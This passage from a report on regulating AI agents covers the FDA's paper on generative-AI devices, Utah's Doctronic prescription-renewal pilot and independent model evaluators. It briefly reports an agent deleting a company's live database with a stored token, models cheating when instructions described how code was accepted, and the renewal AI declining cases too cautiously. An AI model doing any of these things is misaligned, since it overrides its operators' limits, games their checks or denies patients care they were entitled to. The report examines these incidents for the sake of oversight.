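The FDA borrows an idea from the training of doctors to test these devices. Digital Health Insights quotes the paper's view that it "may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" to a device, much as no medical school can examine a student on every patient they will meet. The FDA suggests starting with standard tests of knowledge and safety, then checking the device in clinical settings. One method is shadow deployment, in which the device processes real cases but its answers don't affect care. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if it monitored the product more closely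 afterwards. Lenz says the agency has raised this idea before and, in her experience, has been reluctant to adopt it.

The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA's paper doesn't settle whether a particular AI function is a device at all. This gap matters more for general agents. Whether an agent is a device may depend on what it does, so a maker could rate its product's risk on the FDA's two scales and still not know whether the FDA regulates it.

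### Utah's prescription pilot

Doctronic, an AI health company, runs a service in Utah that renews existing prescriptions. The service is narrow but is planned to become highly autonomous. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so that companies can test AI products. The office signed a 12-month contract with Doctronic in October 2025, and the service launched in January 2026. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the signed version, despite its title.

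The contract limits the AI to 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of 192 drugs. The AI can't issue a new prescription, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The list still includes drugs that can do serious harm if a patient's health has changed, such as apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or the bottle.
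2. The system compares the details with a national prescription database. If the database has a newer prescription with a different dose, a clinician takes over.
3. The AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug is working.
4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI approves the renewal for the patient's chosen pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician.

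Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system, and can also refer it to a physician. Physicians' review of the AI's decisions becomes lighter in three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Physician review under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
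| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

For the physicians, this is a move from L4, where they approve each action, to L5, where they only observe. The purpose, drugs and questions can all stay the same, so the pilot is a good example of autonomy changing while generality doesn't.

Doctronic's founders have described the stages differently. They told Fortune (2026) that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, then a random 10%. The contract lists nine drug classes, so if those are the categories, physicians would check 2,250 renewals before the AI worked alone. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in stage two, but the contract requires physicians to review every case in that stage. The state can amend the plan in writing, so it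 may have agreed to changes, but patients and doctors should be able to find out which version applies.

### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Utah agreed not to take action against Doctronic for letting AI authorise prescription renewals, as long as the company keeps to the contract. The waiver also protects a clinician who is named on a renewal but has had no direct contact with the patient. It doesn't take away an injured patient's right to sue.

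Doctronic told Fortune that it has malpractice insurance covering the AI, which would hold the system to the same legal standard as a doctor. Insurance can pay a claim but doesn't settle who was at fault. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello said that courts haven't decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has yet asked them to.

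It is also unclear whether the FDA has authority over Doctronic's AI. States regulate the practice of medicine, while the FDA regulates medical technology, and Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of medical practice. They wouldn't tell ABC News whether they had asked the FDA for permission, and some experts quoted in its report, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), think the product falls under the agency's authority. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

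Doctors have objected to the way Utah approved the pilot. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for its suspension, and the board's chairman said he and his colleagues had learned of the launch from the news. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan, and it refused to suspend the pilot because physicians were still checking every renewal. The American College of Physicians (2026) later urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

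### What the pilot has found so far

Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months. The first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When that physician wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two supported the AI's recommendation 97% of the time.

For every 1,000 requests, that means about 720 recommended renewals. The first physician would have accepted 655, and at least one physician would have accepted 698. Neither would have accepted the other 22 or so, but the physicians had asked for more information in those cases, so the renewals were not necessarily dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's three-month update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, rates the reported disagreements as a minor-to-moderate risk at most.

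The reviewers reached the 97% figure by a method that favored agreement. A second physician saw the cases the first had doubts about, but apparently not those where the first had agreed, so a second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. The reviewing physicians also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. Physicians thought it was right in 69% of those and too cautious in 31%. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more. That would help patients the AI had turned away unnecessarily, but the agreement rate for the old settings might not apply to the new ones.

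Doctronic has also said that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. According to its proposal to Utah, that figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, whose authors include the company's founders, and measures how often the AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's. The AI and the clinician gave the same top diagnosis in 81% of cases. The consultations weren't prescription renewals, so the pilot's 91% is more relevant.

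After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state. That is reassuring about the AI and physicians working together, but it is much weaker evidence about the AI alone, because a physician could stop a bad renewal before it reached the pharmacy. The numbers are also small. Even if 250 patients came to no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when they deliberately tried to misuse the system, though the state thinks its safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

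Stage three will depend on sampling, which detects common errors much better than rare ones. If the AI issues 10,000 renewals a month and 20 are dangerous, a random 5% sample would miss all 20 about 36% of the time, and a 10% sample about 12% of the time. Even when a sample included a dangerous renewal, the patient might already have taken the drug. Complaints from patients and pharmacists would therefore be an important second check.

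About seven months after it began, the pilot was still in stage one, and the state did not yet have strong evidence that it improved anyone's health. Even so, Utah has continued to approve similar projects. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reported in October that another company had received authorisation for a pilot. According to KPRC AM 950's *'AI-Powered Prescriptions' Pilot Program Announced By Medical Company* (2026), the company is Nolla Health, whose AI can issue acne prescriptions under phased physician oversight.

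Utah could write such a detailed contract only because the job is narrow. Officials could list every permitted drug, define a correct decision and say how many decisions a physician must check. They couldn't write an equivalent list for a general agent. Such an agent could fill in a patient's renewal request on the clinic's website, but a licensed prescriber would still have to approve it. The restriction on who may prescribe applies whatever kind of agent sends the request.

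### Reviewing the model and its maker

Nobody can list all the jobs a general agent will do, so most outside review focuses on the model and the company that trained it. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) compares the METR employees to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

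METR's first major report after the announcement shows what outsiders can learn this way. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, was low as of July 2026. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A business that buys Claude could not have learned this by testing its own agent.

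OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Having four assessors reduces the chance that one group's blind spot will go unnoticed. However, an assessor whose agreed scope is a model's hidden reasoning may never look at how a customer's agent handles refunds.

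The US government has set deadlines but has not so far imposed a legal duty. On 29 September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors a month before the standards are settled. Each company will also hire its own auditor, an arrangement that has long caused conflicts of interest in financial auditing.

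### What a review of the model can miss

PocketOS's agent, supplied by Cursor and running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database using a token that Railway had issued and PocketOS had stored. An evaluator at Anthropic could have studied the model for months without learning about that token. The evaluator might have found that the model sometimes takes drastic action to get past an obstacle, which would have been a useful warning. But only someone who examined the deployment could have found that a routine task in a test environment put customers' bookings at risk.

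A deployment's instructions can matter as much as its permissions. Vaid found far more cheating when the instructions included one sentence about how the system accepted code. Businesses write thousands of such instructions, and the model's developer won't see most of them before an agent starts work. Businesses may also lack the protections in the developer's own products. For instance, auto mode reviews actions in Claude Code, but a company that connects Claude to its own software has to build its own checks.

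A model review also can't show whether the people supervising an agent do their job. An employer's written policy may require a recruiter to read every rejected application, while the recruiter approves 200 rejections in ten minutes. A reviewer would need the employer's logs and a sample of the applications to discover this.

A better review of a deployment would start by listing the agent's accounts and permissions. The reviewer would then test the stop control and check the real outcomes of some completed tasks. The reviewer would have to repeat this after a major change to the model, tools or instructions. This is practical for a hospital with one prescription service. It would be much harder for a company whose 500 employees each connect a general agent to different software, so that company would need standard permissions for everyone.

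### The case for each approach, and its gaps

Supporters of purpose rules can argue that a regulator can define good work precisely within a single field. For example, a hiring assistant should rank similar applicants similarly, whatever their sex or ethnicity, and an auditor can test that. The rule also covers a cheap, simple system that does the same harm as an advanced one.

One objection to purpose rules is that customers can use a general agent for a regulated job that its maker never declared. Suppose meeting the rules for hiring software costs €300,000 a year. A specialist with 100 customers has to recover €3,000 from each. The maker of a general agent can prohibit hiring in its terms and pay nothing, even if customers ignore the ban. Employers would then have a financial reason to choose the less tested product. If regulators instead made the agent's maker responsible for every use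 it could foresee, the maker might have to meet separate rules for hiring, lending and education. It would probably block some of those uses or sell separate versions for them. Purpose rules could therefore favour either general agents or narrow products, depending on how strictly regulators treat disclaimers.

Rules for models deal better with flaws that many products share. Many agents run on the same few model families, so testing those models thoroughly can benefit thousands of products. Only the model's developer, not a small business that buys an agent, can retrain the model or let outsiders examine how it works inside.

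But the danger often comes from how a model is used. A model may be safe for summarising novels and still mark down job applicants who took time off to care for a child. The computing power used to train a model also doesn't measure what a particular agent can do. A model well below the EU's threshold could empty a bank account if given the password, while a much larger one with no tools could only give bad advice.

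The FDA's discussion paper suggests a way to connect the two kinds of review. The company selling a medical device would have to show that the finished product works for its intended use, and the developer of the underlying model could give the FDA a confidential file about the model. Several device makers could refer to the same file. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) stresses that the file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use. This division makes sense because the device maker knows the patients and the developer knows the model. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, notes that the risks listed by the FDA include unclear limits on intended use and poor visibility into other companies' models.

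However, developers would submit these files voluntarily, and only to support an application to sell a device. A general chatbot that isn't sold as a device needs no application, so the FDA might receive a detailed file on a model inside a small medical product but nothing about a chatbot that uses the same model to answer far more patients' questions.
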